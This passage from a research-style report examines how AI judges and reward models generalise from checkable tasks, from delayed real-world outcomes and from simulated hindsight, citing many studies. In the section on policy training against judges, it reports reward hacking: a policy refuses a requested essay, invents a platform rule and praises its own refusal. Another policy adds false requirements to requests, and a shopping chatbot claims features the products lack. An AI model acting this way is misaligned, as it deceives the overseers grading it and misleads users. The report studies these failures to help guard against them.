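If the accuracies are 62%, 68% and 77%, the share is 6/15, or 40%. A negative share means that training on other fields made the judge worse. Nobody can calculate the share for a field without labels. The hope is that the share is well above zero in those fields too, and remains so when a policy trains on the judge's verdicts.

Some of what a judge learns from mathematics could plausibly help on questions without checkable answers. It may learn to check each step against the previous one, look for counterexamples to general claims and ignore a confident tone. A judge that has learned from true labels to disregard boasts like "Correct. Easy win" may also disregard them in a business plan.

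Knowledge of a field is less likely to carry over. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, argues that rewards in medicine, finance and science need components specific to the field, such as a check against clinical guidelines. A judge can't learn from algebra which drugs are dangerous together, or whether readers prefer a plain style to an ornate one. Practice in mathematics could also make the judge worse at questions with many good answers, if it teaches the judge to expect only one. A judge can grade the solution to an equation well by comparing it with its own, but this doesn't suit poems, because a good poem need not resemble the one the judge would have written.

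A judge can also learn a cue that works in many fields without being a sign of truth. *Generalization Analogies* (2023) reports that reward models typically give higher scores to text with low perplexity, meaning text that a language model can easily predict. This tendency partly explains both their success on questions very unlike their training data and some of their human-like mistakes. But a policy trained against the judge can learn to make wrong answers just as predictable as right ones, so accuracy that depends on this cue could disappear.

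### The hidden-label test

A developer can imitate an uncheckable field by hiding the labels of a checkable one.

1. Choose several fields with reliable labels and set one aside.
2. Train the judge on the others. Use only those fields to choose its settings and decide when to stop.
3. Train a policy on questions from the hidden field, with the judge's verdicts as its only reward, and save some of its answers at regular intervals.
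4. Open the hidden labels and calculate the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates for each interval.
5. Repeat the test with other hidden fields, some close to the training fields and some far from them.

The results need a comparison with the original judge and with one trained on the hidden field's own labels. A judge trained on shuffled labels is also a useful comparison, because it can learn the required format but nothing about correctness. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, reinforcement learning improved the judges mainly by reducing malformed outputs from 5–10% to less than 1%. A gain of several points in another field could also come from fewer malformed outputs.

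Researchers have varied the distance between training and test data in several ways. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) tests reward models trained on general chat at three distances: on new examples of the same kind, on answers that GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, and on mathematics and code. *VersaPRM* (2025) tests six checkers of mathematical reasoning steps on about 2,000 college-level questions in 14 subjects, including law and philosophy. *ContextPRM* (2025) uses a grid that pairs each training field with each test field, which can show whether training in one field helps with some fields more than others.

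A developer should rank the fields by distance before looking at the labels, because it is easy to find an order afterwards that could make the results look like a trend. These designs also leave out step 3, so they measure accuracy on answers that no policy has learned to tailor to the judge.

According to *ContextPRM*, existing step checkers are limited outside mathematics because they learned what correctness looks like in particular fields. It reports better results from training a checker on whether each step is coherent with its context. Coherence therefore seems to carry over better than mathematical correctness, but it is a weaker standard, since an argument can be coherent and still start from a false premise. *VersaPRM* uses multiple-choice questions, and even those in philosophy have one right option, so its test cannot detect a checker's habit of expecting a single right answer,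 which would be harmful on questions that don't have one.

### Judges trained on checkable and open questions

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, turned questions with and without checkable answers into judging tasks with known answers. The judge reads two responses and earns a reward of 1 for choosing the better one. For 5,000 mathematics problems, one response reached the right answer and the other did not. For 17,000 requests from chatbot users, a helper model altered the request and answered the altered version, and that answer served as the worse response.

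The second method produces a kind of planted error. If a user asks for a vegetarian dinner for four, the worse response might offer a fish dinner for two. This teaches the judge to notice when a response doesn't fit the request, but not which of two suitable dinners people would enjoy more.

The researchers trained judges with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The table gives each judge's change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the model it was trained from.

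| Test | What decides the right verdict | 8B judge | 70B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Known answers, as in training | +7.1 | +12.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | Known answers in many college subjects | +9.3 | +6.9 |
| MBPP-Plus | Tests run on short programs | +3.0 | +6.4 |
| IFEval | A program that checks instructions such as length limits | +1.2 | +5.0 |
| GPQA | Known answers in graduate-level science | +1.8 | +4.7 |
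| PPE Preference | People's choices between chatbot responses | +3.9 | +0.4 |

The gain on programs is encouraging because the judges did not train on any labels from code tests, although some of the chatbot requests may have involved code. On human preferences, however, the larger judge gained only 0.4 points, which could be due to chance even with 10,200 comparisons. This test also left less room to improve, since people disagree and no model in the comparison scored above 68.3%. The smaller judge improved more on preferences than on programs, so its results don't show a steady decline as the tests get further from the training data.

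Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the 70B judge is better than the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on questions without checkable answers. On RewardBench, a standard test for judges, the 70B judge scored 90.1% to DeepSeek-R1's 83.6% on difficult chat questions, and 91.9% to 86.4% on safety. But they also used the overall RewardBench score to select their model, which is against the rules of the hidden-label test. On human preferences, DeepSeek-R1 scored higher, 68.0% to 66.3%.

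The judges also trained on both kinds of question together, so the gain on preferences can't be credited to mathematics alone. Training reduced but did not remove their sensitivity to the order of the responses, a fault unrelated to the subject. When the two responses swapped places, the original 8B model changed its verdict on 44% of the pairs with known answers. The trained judge did so on 37%, or 29% when training rewarded it only for being right in both orders.

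In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) also rewarded correct verdicts. A helper model wrote several assessments of each case, and the researchers kept those that reached the labelled verdict. They trained the judge to imitate these assessments and added a term to the loss for the verdict itself. The labels included human judgements and known answers to knowledge questions. The researchers compared three versions of the added term. One raised the average score on four tests by 2.2 points, mostly through a gain on a single test, and the other two changed it by less than 0.4 points.

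On JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can recognise correct answers, the 7-billion-parameter version improved from 23.2 to 63.1. Some of that gain may come from familiarity with the material, since the training data and the test both drew on college knowledge questions. On the researchers' own test of open user requests, this version improved only from 57.1 to 60.5. The 32-billion-parameter version rose from 59.8 to 65.5 on JudgeBench but fell from 63.0 to 62.2 on the open requests.

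The ground truth for those open requests was the majority verdict of three language models, so the judge could have scored low by disagreeing with them when they were wrong. The contrast is still consistent with results for the larger J1 judge, which improved mostly on checkable answers. VeriCUA's judge of computer tasks also improved less on unfamiliar kinds of software, although the outcomes it judged were all checkable.

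### A critic updated on checkable tasks

The open model Kimi K2 (2025) applies the idea to a co-trained judge. According to its paper, the model acts as its own critic, scoring its work on tasks such as research reports against written criteria. During the same training, the critic also learns from the current policy's attempts at checkable tasks, with their true rewards as labels.

The design is meant to carry judging skill over from checkable tasks to subjective ones, such as assessing research reports, but the published scores don't establish that it does. They measure the finished model on tasks such as programming and using tools. They don't compare the critic's accuracy on open tasks before and after the updates, or the finished model with one whose critic stayed fixed.

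A developer could test this with the same system by hiding the labels of one checkable task, such as programming, and having the critic score the answers against written criteria, as it would score a report. The developer could then compare those scores with the true test results to see whether updates on the other tasks had made the scores more accurate.

### What happens when a policy trains against the judge

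*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* shows most clearly why step 3 is needed. The researchers trained small judges to reproduce the 0-to-9 scores that a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, gave to answers to a wide range of requests. They then trained policies against these judges and measured progress with gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge.

The table compares each judge's agreement with the reference judge on a fixed test to what happened during policy training. An agreement score of 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

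| Judge | Agreement before policy training | The policy's score from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria written by the reference judge | 89.7 | Showed similar reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, trained only on the reference scores | 86.0 | Showed similar reward hacking |
| 8B, trained on medium-length reasoning by the reference judge | 86.0 | Better, but usually below the two judges below |
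| 4B, trained on long reasoning by the reference judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, trained on long reasoning by the reference judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Agreement on the fixed test did not predict these outcomes. The 14B judge with written criteria had the highest agreement but still led to reward hacking, while the 4B judge had the lowest and appeared to work.

But the apparent successes were also failures, because the policies had learned to deceive the judges. The policies improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps before their scores jumped, and the researchers discovered the deception when they read the answers. One user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The policy refused and cited a platform rule against writing essays. It then added a line marking the end of the response, followed by praise for its own refusal and an invented rule that banned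 exactly what the user had asked for. The reference judge treated this rule as real and gave the answer 9 out of 9.

The policy used this strategy consistently in the 100 examples the researchers inspected. They rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to warn about the pattern, but the judge still failed to detect it, so the reference score did not reflect quality.

A second benchmark gave equally misleading results. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 rated this policy's responses above those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. That score placed the 8-billion-parameter policy above Gemini 2.5, but the policy scored only 39% on a set of harder requests. Another policy, trained against a judge that compared two answers at a time, scored 91% on creative writing and 86% on the harder requests. It had learned to add false requirements to the user's request,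 choosing ones that its own answer met and the other answer might not.

These judges trained on the same general kind of request they later scored, so the experiment does not test transfer from mathematics. It suggests that success in an unfamiliar field would be even harder. It also shows why the hidden labels in step 4 must have a truth anchor. Another model would have approved a policy that refused to write the essay, but a person would have noticed the missing essay after reading one response.

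A judge that is accurate enough for audits may still be too inaccurate to train a policy. In *RLVP* (2026), a model criticised its own actions on tasks where every attempt failed. It caught every violation that a fixed rule caught, but also flagged about 6% of acceptable behaviour. Training with the rule worked in every run, while training with the critic had no effect. A frozen critic failed in the same way, so the cause was the critic's errors rather than its updates. When the question was whether an action matched the user's intent, which no simple rule could express, the critic was useful for finding violations afterwards but collapsed as a training reward.

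### Transfer in policies

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, studied a related question about policies. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts at a time, varying the type of prompt and whether the reward came from an answer key or from a reward model. The reward model was trained on human preferences and was given no reference answers.

| Training prompts and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Open requests (AlpacaEval 2) | Open requests (Arena-Hard) |
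|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer key | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on chat improved mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics did. But on two tests of open requests, training on mathematics with an answer key produced only part of the gain from chat training: 45% on AlpacaEval 2 and 71% on Arena-Hard. General-Reasoner-4B, which trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, did not close the gap, scoring 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0 on Arena-Hard.

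This asymmetry may not hold for judges, because writing a good answer is a different skill from recognising one. If it does, developers need transfer in the weaker direction, from checkable questions to open ones. Part of the gain from mathematics may also come from learning to answer a request at all, which an untrained base model often has to do, rather than from learning what makes an answer good.

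On mathematics prompts, the reward model trained on preferences was nearly as useful as the answer key. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong preference model may already encode some aspects of correctness. This would be transfer from open questions to checkable ones, but the preference data may have included mathematics. The runs also lasted only 60 rounds, which may have been too short for training to expose the reward model's weaknesses.

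Another language model, Qwen2-72B, scored the responses to open requests. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the same responses, the order stayed the same, but chat training's lead on Arena-Hard over training on mathematics with an answer key shrank from 15.2 points to 7.7. The two models may still share a weakness like the one the invented refusals exploited.

### Questions that nobody can settle

Success in hidden fields may be weak evidence of skill on questions that nobody can settle. Every field in the test has labels because somebody could find the answers. Other questions may lack labels for reasons that also make them harder to judge, such as evidence too long to read or standards that experts disagree on.

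Even without this difference, the number of fields limits the conclusion more than the number of questions in each. If a judge passed the test in all 14 subjects in *VersaPRM*, the results would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with failure in up to 19% of similar fields. This calculation treats the subjects as independent draws and does not cover fields of a different kind.

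*Generalization Analogies* accepts that direct tests are impossible in fields that are hard to measure, and proposes predicting results there from 69 loosely similar changes between training and test data that researchers can measure. It argues that a developer who can control how a reward model generalises across these changes is more likely to succeed when the stakes are higher. The trend in a judge's gains as fields get further from its training is similar evidence. A judge whose gains stay at 8 points from nearby fields to remote ones deserves more trust in the next field than one whose gains fall from 8 points to zero.

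How much further to trust the judge depends on why the new question has no checkable answer. If the answer is just too slow or difficult to check, the developer can test the judge on problems that take an expert an hour, a day and then a week. The new question differs from these only in degree, so the trend in the judge's accuracy helps predict how well it will do. If the question is a matter of taste, testing on harder problems is the wrong approach because there is no hidden fact for the judge to discover. The developer first has to decide whose preferences count and then collect labels from those people.

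A third possibility is that the available evidence does not settle the question, in which case a better judge should become less certain instead of choosing one answer. A developer can test this by taking questions with known answers and removing the decisive evidence, such as the only passage of a story that reveals who committed a crime. If two suspects remain equally likely, the judge should give each a probability of about 50%. A judge that still gives one of them 95% has learned to give confident answers even when the transcript does not support them, and measuring its accuracy on complete stories would not reveal this fault.

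## Waiting for real-world outcomes and training on them

Some questions can't be settled today but will have an answer later, such as whether a company's business plan will make it profitable within two years. A developer can record the judge's estimate of the plan's chances, wait, and train the judge on the outcome. The outcome is a truth anchor for that question as long as the judge's verdict doesn't influence it.

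### From a forecast to an update

Training on a delayed outcome takes five steps.

1. The judge reads a transcript and states the probability q that a certain event will happen by a certain date. The developer writes down in advance what will count as the event happening.
2. The developer stores the transcript, the probability and the evidence that the judge saw.
3. When the date arrives, the developer records the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.
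4. A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier penalty (q − o)², scores the forecast.
5. The training algorithm updates the judge to lower its average penalty.

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran this loop on live events. Each evening at 20:00, the system prepared 500 yes-or-no questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether the high in Dallas would be 84–85°F. A language model searched the web and gave a probability, four times per question. At 20:30 the next evening, the system looked up the outcomes and updated the model, using the negative Brier penalty as the reward. After eight days, the three models trained this way, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters, were generally more accurate and better calibrated on a common set of 500 questions.

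On average, 36% of the outcomes were not available at the scheduled time, and the system discarded those questions. If postponed or slowly reported events are harder to predict, the models were trained on too few of them.

As in most experiments with delayed outcomes, these models forecast public events and did not score another model's work. The results show that a model can learn from outcomes, but not how well a judge would score a policy that is learning to fool it.

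### How many outcomes it takes

A good forecast can look bad by chance. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and one judge says 0.7 while another says 0.6.

| Outcome | Chance | Penalty for 0.7 | Penalty for 0.6 | Advantage of the better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| It doesn't happen | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.36 | −0.13 |

The better forecast has an average advantage of 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01, but the advantage varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2 × √(0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.092. After n independent questions, the standard error of the average is 0.092/√n, so the advantage equals two standard errors when n is about 340.

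More generally, if the true chance is p and the worse forecast is off by d, the number of questions needed is 16p(1 − p)/d². An error of 0.3 shows up after about 37 outcomes, while an error of 0.05 takes about 1,300. A badly mistaken judge can therefore be detected fairly quickly, but refining a good one is slow. The questions also have to be independent, because 50 forecasts that all depend on one election provide much less information than 50 about unrelated events.

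Training repeatedly on the same outcomes makes the problem worse, because the judge can memorise what happened and treat chance events as foreseeable. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn that forecasts can drift towards 0% or 100% after enough passes through the data, and suggest precautions such as stopping training early.

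For rare events, they also consider using the price in a prediction market as the label. If an event's true chance is 0.7, a single outcome, recorded as 0 or 1, misses it by 0.7 or 0.3, which gives a root mean square error of about 0.46. If market prices for similar events are consistently off by 0.1, the price is the better label until the developer has about 21 comparable outcomes to average, since 0.46/√21 ≈ 0.1. A market price is still a collective human judgement, so a judge trained only on prices would learn the traders' shared mistakes.

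### Labels that arrive late

If an outcome takes 90 days to arrive and the policy updates every week, each label applies to an answer from a policy about 13 updates old. The judge gets no outcome labels for any trick the policy has learned in the last three months. In *FutureWorld*, the wait was one day and the models updated daily, so the labels were only one update old.

Once the outcome is known, the developer can have the current judge read the stored transcript and make a new forecast, then use the outcome to train the judge on that forecast instead of its old one. This works only if the judge hasn't already learned about the outcome. The transcript itself is still out of date, and reweighting can only partly correct for that.

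A developer can get fresher labels by including some questions that resolve within days, but training on them may teach the judge to recognise plans that start well rather than plans that succeed.

### Forecasting events that have already happened

Developers can avoid the wait by using past events that the model doesn't know about. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. They report that every event resolved after the model's training data ended.

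For each question, the researchers froze a collection of news articles at the forecast date and generated the question from those articles alone. They left out articles with missing or unclear publication dates. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read later news to decide whether the event had happened. It was not given the forecasts and stayed fixed during training. The researchers discarded events it could not settle with high confidence.

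The reward was the negative of the logarithmic penalty, so a forecast of 0.9 scored −0.11 when the event happened and −2.30 when it didn't. The model made four forecasts for each question, and training reinforced those that scored above the average of the four.

| Test | Model | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus | Qwen3-32B, original | 0.247 | 0.218 |
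| | Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 |
| | Qwen3-235B, original | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| 500 questions generated by the researchers' method | Qwen3-32B, original | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| | Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| | Qwen3-235B, original | 0.226 | 0.170 |

Lower is better in both columns. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. On the Metaculus questions, the Brier score fell by 27% and the calibration error halved. On the researchers' own questions, the Brier score fell by 19%.

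The original model was a weak starting point, since answering 50% to every question gives a Brier score of 0.25. Much of the gain could have come from making its probabilities less extreme. A calibration error of 0.22 adds at least about 0.22² ≈ 0.05 to the Brier score, and the total improvement was 0.07. Turtel and colleagues did not test whether simply adjusting the original forecasts would have done nearly as well. This matters for a judge because a policy usually learns by comparing scores, and a judge that only becomes less overconfident may still rank answers in the same order.

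All four researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, and the paper directs readers to the company's data-generation platform. Their commercial interest makes independent results more important.

In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Georgia Tech and Amazon trained GLM-4.5-Air to search for evidence and forecast the same event on several dates before it resolved. Its Brier score improved by about 14% on two tests, falling from 0.731 to 0.626 on one and from 0.612 to 0.528 on the other. These scores are higher than those in *Future-as-Label* because many questions had more than two possible outcomes, and the penalty is summed over all of them. The researchers also swapped the evidence gathered by the original and trained models, and found that training had improved both the search for evidence and the use of it.

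Forecasting each event on several dates worked better than forecasting it on one. Using several dates produced 3,965 training tasks from 1,028 events, but the forecasts for each event share one outcome, so the extra tasks do little to average out luck.

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model in a single pass over more than 2,100 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They report that calibration improved by 30–40% and that the model made 2.25 searches per attempt instead of 3.8. It scored slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5 (0.254 against 0.256, where lower is better), but on 265 questions that difference is probably too small to be meaningful.

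### A training formula that rewards overconfidence

A proper scoring rule does not guarantee honest probabilities if the training algorithm changes the scores. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, and Ye and colleagues prove that this can change the probability the model learns to state.

Suppose the true chance is again 0.7 and the judge's forecasts vary slightly around 0.7. Small differences between forecasts change the Brier penalty in proportion to 0.3 if the event happens and 0.7 if it doesn't. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference in scale, so updates after the event happens count too much. In a large group, the judge learns as if the chance were

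(0.7/0.3) / (0.7/0.3 + 0.3/0.7) ≈ 0.84.

Once its forecasts reach 0.84, the same calculation gives a target of about 0.93, and further updates push the forecasts towards 1. The remedy, which Ye and colleagues and Turtel and colleagues both used, is to subtract the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. In *AlphaBet*, the division made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the outcome the model rated most likely was correct, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

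### Replaying saved games

Among these experiments, only *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (Liu, Che and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge on delayed outcomes and then uses it to reward a policy. It also compares outcome labels with labels from a stronger model on the same training examples, so it is the clearest test of label sources.

The researchers used Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which players build cities, develop technologies and fight over many turns. The game keeps a running score, but a player who invests in growth may trail for a while and still finish ahead. They call a pair of positions a "scoreboard trap" if the one with the higher current score leads to the worse final result. Among pairs with a clear difference in outcome, 26% were traps. The share fell from 55% in the first tenth of the game to 8% in the last.

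To label a position, the researchers saved the game, had its built-in computer players finish it eight times, and used the average final score as the position's value. They added positions from their own agent's games, each labeled with the single final score of its game. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,800 pairs of positions to predict which one would end with the higher score, using only a text description of what the player could see. The table compares this model with other judges on games left out of training.

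| Judge | Correct on trap pairs | Correct on other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The current score | 0% | 100% |
| The 7B model before training | 26.0% | 76.6% |
| Five frontier models | 25.8–34.3% | 79–82% |
| The 7B model trained on game outcomes | 77.5% | 87.8% |

The frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, did worse on traps than random guessing, which would be right half the time. They mostly favoured the player who was ahead. Warning them that the score could mislead raised their accuracy only to 32–38%.

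The label comparison used two judges, trained with the same method on a smaller set of 3,592 pairs. The judge trained on replay outcomes was right on 61.0% of the held-out traps, while the judge trained on the preferences of GPT-5.6-sol, a frontier model, was right on 39.1%. On other pairs, their accuracies were 85.9% and 76.3%, respectively.

The frontier model's labels matched the outcomes on 68% of the training pairs but only 49% of the traps, so they contained almost no information about which position in a trap was better. The preference-trained judge seems to have learned the frontier model's general preference for a high score. Each judge comes from one training run. The preference-trained judge's 95% interval, 24–48%, is below chance, while the outcome-trained judge's, 48–68%, just includes it. The stronger result of 77.5% comes from the larger training set.

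The advantage was less certain under a different set of Freeciv rules. The outcome-trained judge was right on 59% of traps, and GPT-6 Astra, the best frontier model, was right on 49%. That gap could be due to chance.

The trained judge is good at traps, but it is more accurate than the current score only when traps make up more than about 14% of all pairs. If the share of traps is t, the score is right on 1 − t of all pairs and the judge on 0.775t + 0.878(1 − t). With 26% traps, the judge would be right 85% of the time and the score 74%, but late in the game the score would be more accurate.

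The results of policy training fit this calculation. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter agent in stages, starting with the last turns of the game. In the stage with 80 turns left, when traps were common, training on the judge's scores raised the agent's final score by 8.9 points, compared with 5.0 for rewarding only the final score and 0.8 for rewarding the current score. In the full 120-turn stage, the judge alone raised it by 2.8 points, compared with 2.9 for the final-score reward and 4.9 for the current-score reward. At turns 10 to 29, the judge's ranking of positions was almost unrelated to the final scores. Switching from a simpler reward to the judge around turn 35 gave gains of about 5.2 points, but the best agent trained this way scored 23.4, about the same as the 23.2 and 23.3 achieved with the simpler rewards.

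The judge did not change while the agent trained. The system compared each new position with a few reference positions with known final scores, and replaced those references with more recent ones as the agent improved. The study supports outcome labels over a frontier model's preferences, but it does not test a judge that keeps learning.

Saved games also make waiting for outcomes unusually practical. Averaging eight replays makes the random error about 2.8 times smaller than in one game, and a researcher can return to the same position to try another move. A company can't launch the same product eight times from the same day, so outside a simulator, a developer has to average over many different cases, which may not be comparable.

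### Outcomes seen only for actions taken

A judge's verdicts can determine which outcomes are observed. Suppose it reviews 1,000 research plans and approves 200, of which 160 succeed. It can learn that its approvals are right 80% of the time. If 300 of the 800 rejected plans would also have succeeded, it won't learn of those mistakes, because the plans were never carried out. The policy will learn to stop proposing such plans, so they will disappear from later data too.

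The shopping experiment in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had the same gap. People who bought a product later learned whether it met their requirements, but those who bought nothing received no further information.

The developer could carry out a random 5% of the rejected plans, or 40 of the 800. About 15 would succeed, and counting each one 20 times would give the correct estimate of 300. This is expensive, and unacceptable if a bad plan could cause serious harm. Forecasts of public events usually avoid the problem because the outcomes become known regardless of what the model predicts.

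### Judgements that change the outcome

If people act on a forecast, they may make it come true. For example, a bank might survive if nobody worries about it but fail if a trusted judge predicts that it will. Lee and colleagues list self-fulfilling predictions among the challenges for AI forecasting.

Suppose the probability of failure the judge announces, f, becomes the true probability. Its expected Brier penalty is then f(1 − f), which is 0.25 at f = 0.5, 0.09 at 0.9 and about 0.01 at 0.99. The judge gets its best score by making the outcome certain, and the score is the same whether it foresaw a failure or caused it.

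A developer can prevent this by keeping the forecasts secret until the outcomes are known. That is impossible when the verdict decides whether a plan goes ahead. In that case, the developer could train only on cases where someone made the decision without seeing the verdict.

### Leaked answers

When a developer trains a judge on past events, the outcomes can leak to it. A search may return an article updated after the event, or the judge may have read about the result in pretraining. The judge then learns to find or remember the answer instead of weighing the evidence. It scores very well in training but worse when it has to forecast events that haven't happened yet. Lee and colleagues report that such leaks helped inflate early claims that language models could match the best human forecasters.

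Masking articles by date reduces the risk, but it depends on accurate dates. As a further safeguard, Ye and colleagues used only events from after the public release of their starting model. Live questions are safer still, because nobody can leak an outcome that doesn't exist yet. However, the models in *FutureWorld* could look up current odds on prediction markets. A model that copies those odds will learn little about how to judge for itself, even though looking them up isn't a leak.

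### Results that come too late

Some outcomes take longer to observe than the whole training project lasts. It may take 30 years to find out whether a new building material is durable. Other outcomes arrive quickly but still too late to be useful, because a judge that approves a catastrophic action is corrected only after the damage has happened.

Developers can use an early indicator instead, such as the material's condition after a year, but an indicator that works for short projects may fail for slightly longer ones. In the Freeciv study, the current score's average correlation with the final score was 0.81 in 60-turn games, 0.53 in 70-turn games and only 0.12 in 80-turn games, though these figures come from ten games of each length.

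Lee and colleagues suggest using a later forecast as the label while the event is still undecided. If new evidence moves a market price from 60% to 95%, 95% can be the target for the original forecast. When no market exists, the model can make the later forecast itself. Unlike a judge that repeats its own verdict, it has new information from the world, but the accuracy of its label depends on how well it interprets that information.

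### Simulated hindsight

Another way to avoid the wait is to simulate the outcome. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang and colleagues trained a chatbot to advise shoppers. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the shopper has to ask about them.

1. A language model playing the shopper states a requirement, such as an 8K television, and asks the chatbot for advice.
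2. The shopper buys one of the products or nothing.
3. A world model, meaning a model that predicts the consequences of actions, simulates what happens next. For instance, the shopper may discover that the television isn't 8K.
4. The shopper compares two such experiences and says which service was better.
5. The chatbot trains on these preferences, either directly or through a reward model that has learned them.

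For comparison, they trained another chatbot on ratings that the simulated shopper gave before learning the outcome. They measured success by the shopper's true benefit, which was −1 for a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

With Llama-2-7B, training on immediate ratings raised normalised satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average true benefit was −0.71. The chatbot had learned to claim features that the products lacked. Training with simulated hindsight instead gave a satisfaction of 0.41 and a true benefit of 0.18.

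Liang and colleagues then tested chatbots based on Llama-3-8B with 200 people. Immediate satisfaction was nearly the same with hindsight training (3.69 out of 5) as without it (3.74). But the true benefit was 0.43 with hindsight training and −0.16 without it, and 23% of buyers regretted their purchase with hindsight training, compared with 64% without it.

The method works because the world model simulates the outcome without access to the chatbot's sales pitch. A false claim may persuade the shopper to buy a television without changing what the television can do. Replacing the 70-billion-parameter world model with the chatbot's own, smaller model reduced the true benefit only from 0.18 to 0.12.

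Simulated hindsight lacks the evidence that only the real event can provide. The shopping task suited simulation because a table listed each product's features, so the correct consequence of a purchase was already known. If a world model simulates patients recovering on a medicine that does not work, a judge trained on those recoveries will learn the same mistake. The policy may also exploit a weakness in the simulator. For example, the world model has to read a research plan to predict whether it will work, so the policy can learn to write plans that succeed only in the simulation.

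## Combining signals and deciding when to update the judge

No single label source covers everything a judge has to grade, so a developer who needs one judge for many kinds of work has to combine sources. This takes five steps.

1. List the kinds of questions the policy will answer and the sources that can label each kind.
2. Set aside audit labels before training starts.
3. Spend true labels where the other sources disagree, and on a small random sample of the rest.
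4. Give each source a weight, and measure how much it really contributes to the updates.
5. Decide how often to update the judge and which old labels to keep.

For a coding assistant, tests can show whether a program works, but only people can say whether it is easy to read. It may take months of bug reports to show whether it is easy to maintain. If some questions on the list have no truth anchor, the judge's accuracy on them depends on what it learned from other kinds of questions, and the developer should trust the judge less on those questions.

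### How many true labels are enough

In the 1,000-answer example, human labellers accept 90% of the 200 false answers with a persuasive feature. Suppose a share *a* of the labels on those answers is true and the rest are human. The true labels all reject, so the judge learns to accept such an answer with probability

0.9 × (1 − a).

This falls below one half only when *a* exceeds 4/9, or about 44%, so the developer needs true labels on 89 of the 200 persuasive answers. If the developer chooses which answers to label at random, only a fifth of the true labels go to persuasive answers, so it needs 445 in total.

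Giving each true label the weight of *w* human labels reduces the required share of true labels to 4/(5*w* + 4), which is 7.4% for *w* = 10.

Choosing answers to label where two sources disagree also helps, even if nobody has noticed the persuasive feature yet. Suppose a second source, such as a judge that solves each question before reading the answer, is right on 80% of answers regardless of style. It disagrees with the labellers on 148 of the 200 persuasive answers and 160 of the other 800, so nearly half of the disagreements involve the feature, compared with a fifth of all answers.

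| Where the true labels go | Labels needed at equal weight | Labels needed at ten times the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Answers chosen at random | 445 | 75 |
| Answers on which the second source disagrees with the labellers | 172 | 31 |
| Only answers with the persuasive feature | 89 | 15 |

Heavy weighting adds noise. If 15 labels are true and 185 are human, and each true label gets ten times the weight of a human one, the 200 labels are only about as informative as 67 equally weighted ones, and a mistake in a true label counts ten times as much as a mistake in a human one.

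A developer who has identified the feature can use true labels more efficiently by estimating how often the labellers are wrong. Suppose the developer picks five persuasive answers at random from those the labellers accepted, and all five turn out to be false. With 95% confidence, at most 45% of the accepted answers in this group are true. The developer can then replace every human acceptance in the group with a target of 0.45 or less, which lowers the judge's average score for the group to about 0.41. Twenty checks with the same result would lower it to about 0.13. Unlike the 44% share, the number of checks doesn't grow with the amount of data. But the estimate applies only to the answers the developer sampled from, and the developer has to renew it as the policy changes.

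The 44% threshold also assumes that the judge only accepts or rejects answers. If the policy trains on the judge's score itself, a false answer with the feature may still score higher than one without it. A judge that can recognise the other false answers scores them at 0, so adding the feature raises a false answer's score until every label on the feature is true. A judge that can't recognise them scores answers without the feature at 62.5%, so adding the feature stops helping once *a* exceeds about 31%.

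### A few true answers in a long training run

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested how much a small share of true answers can help. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the school mathematics questions in GSM8K. After each solution, they asked an evaluator "Is the answer correct?" and used the log probability of "Yes" as the reward. The evaluator was the policy itself with its current parameters, so the judge changed whenever the policy did, but they did not train it on labels.

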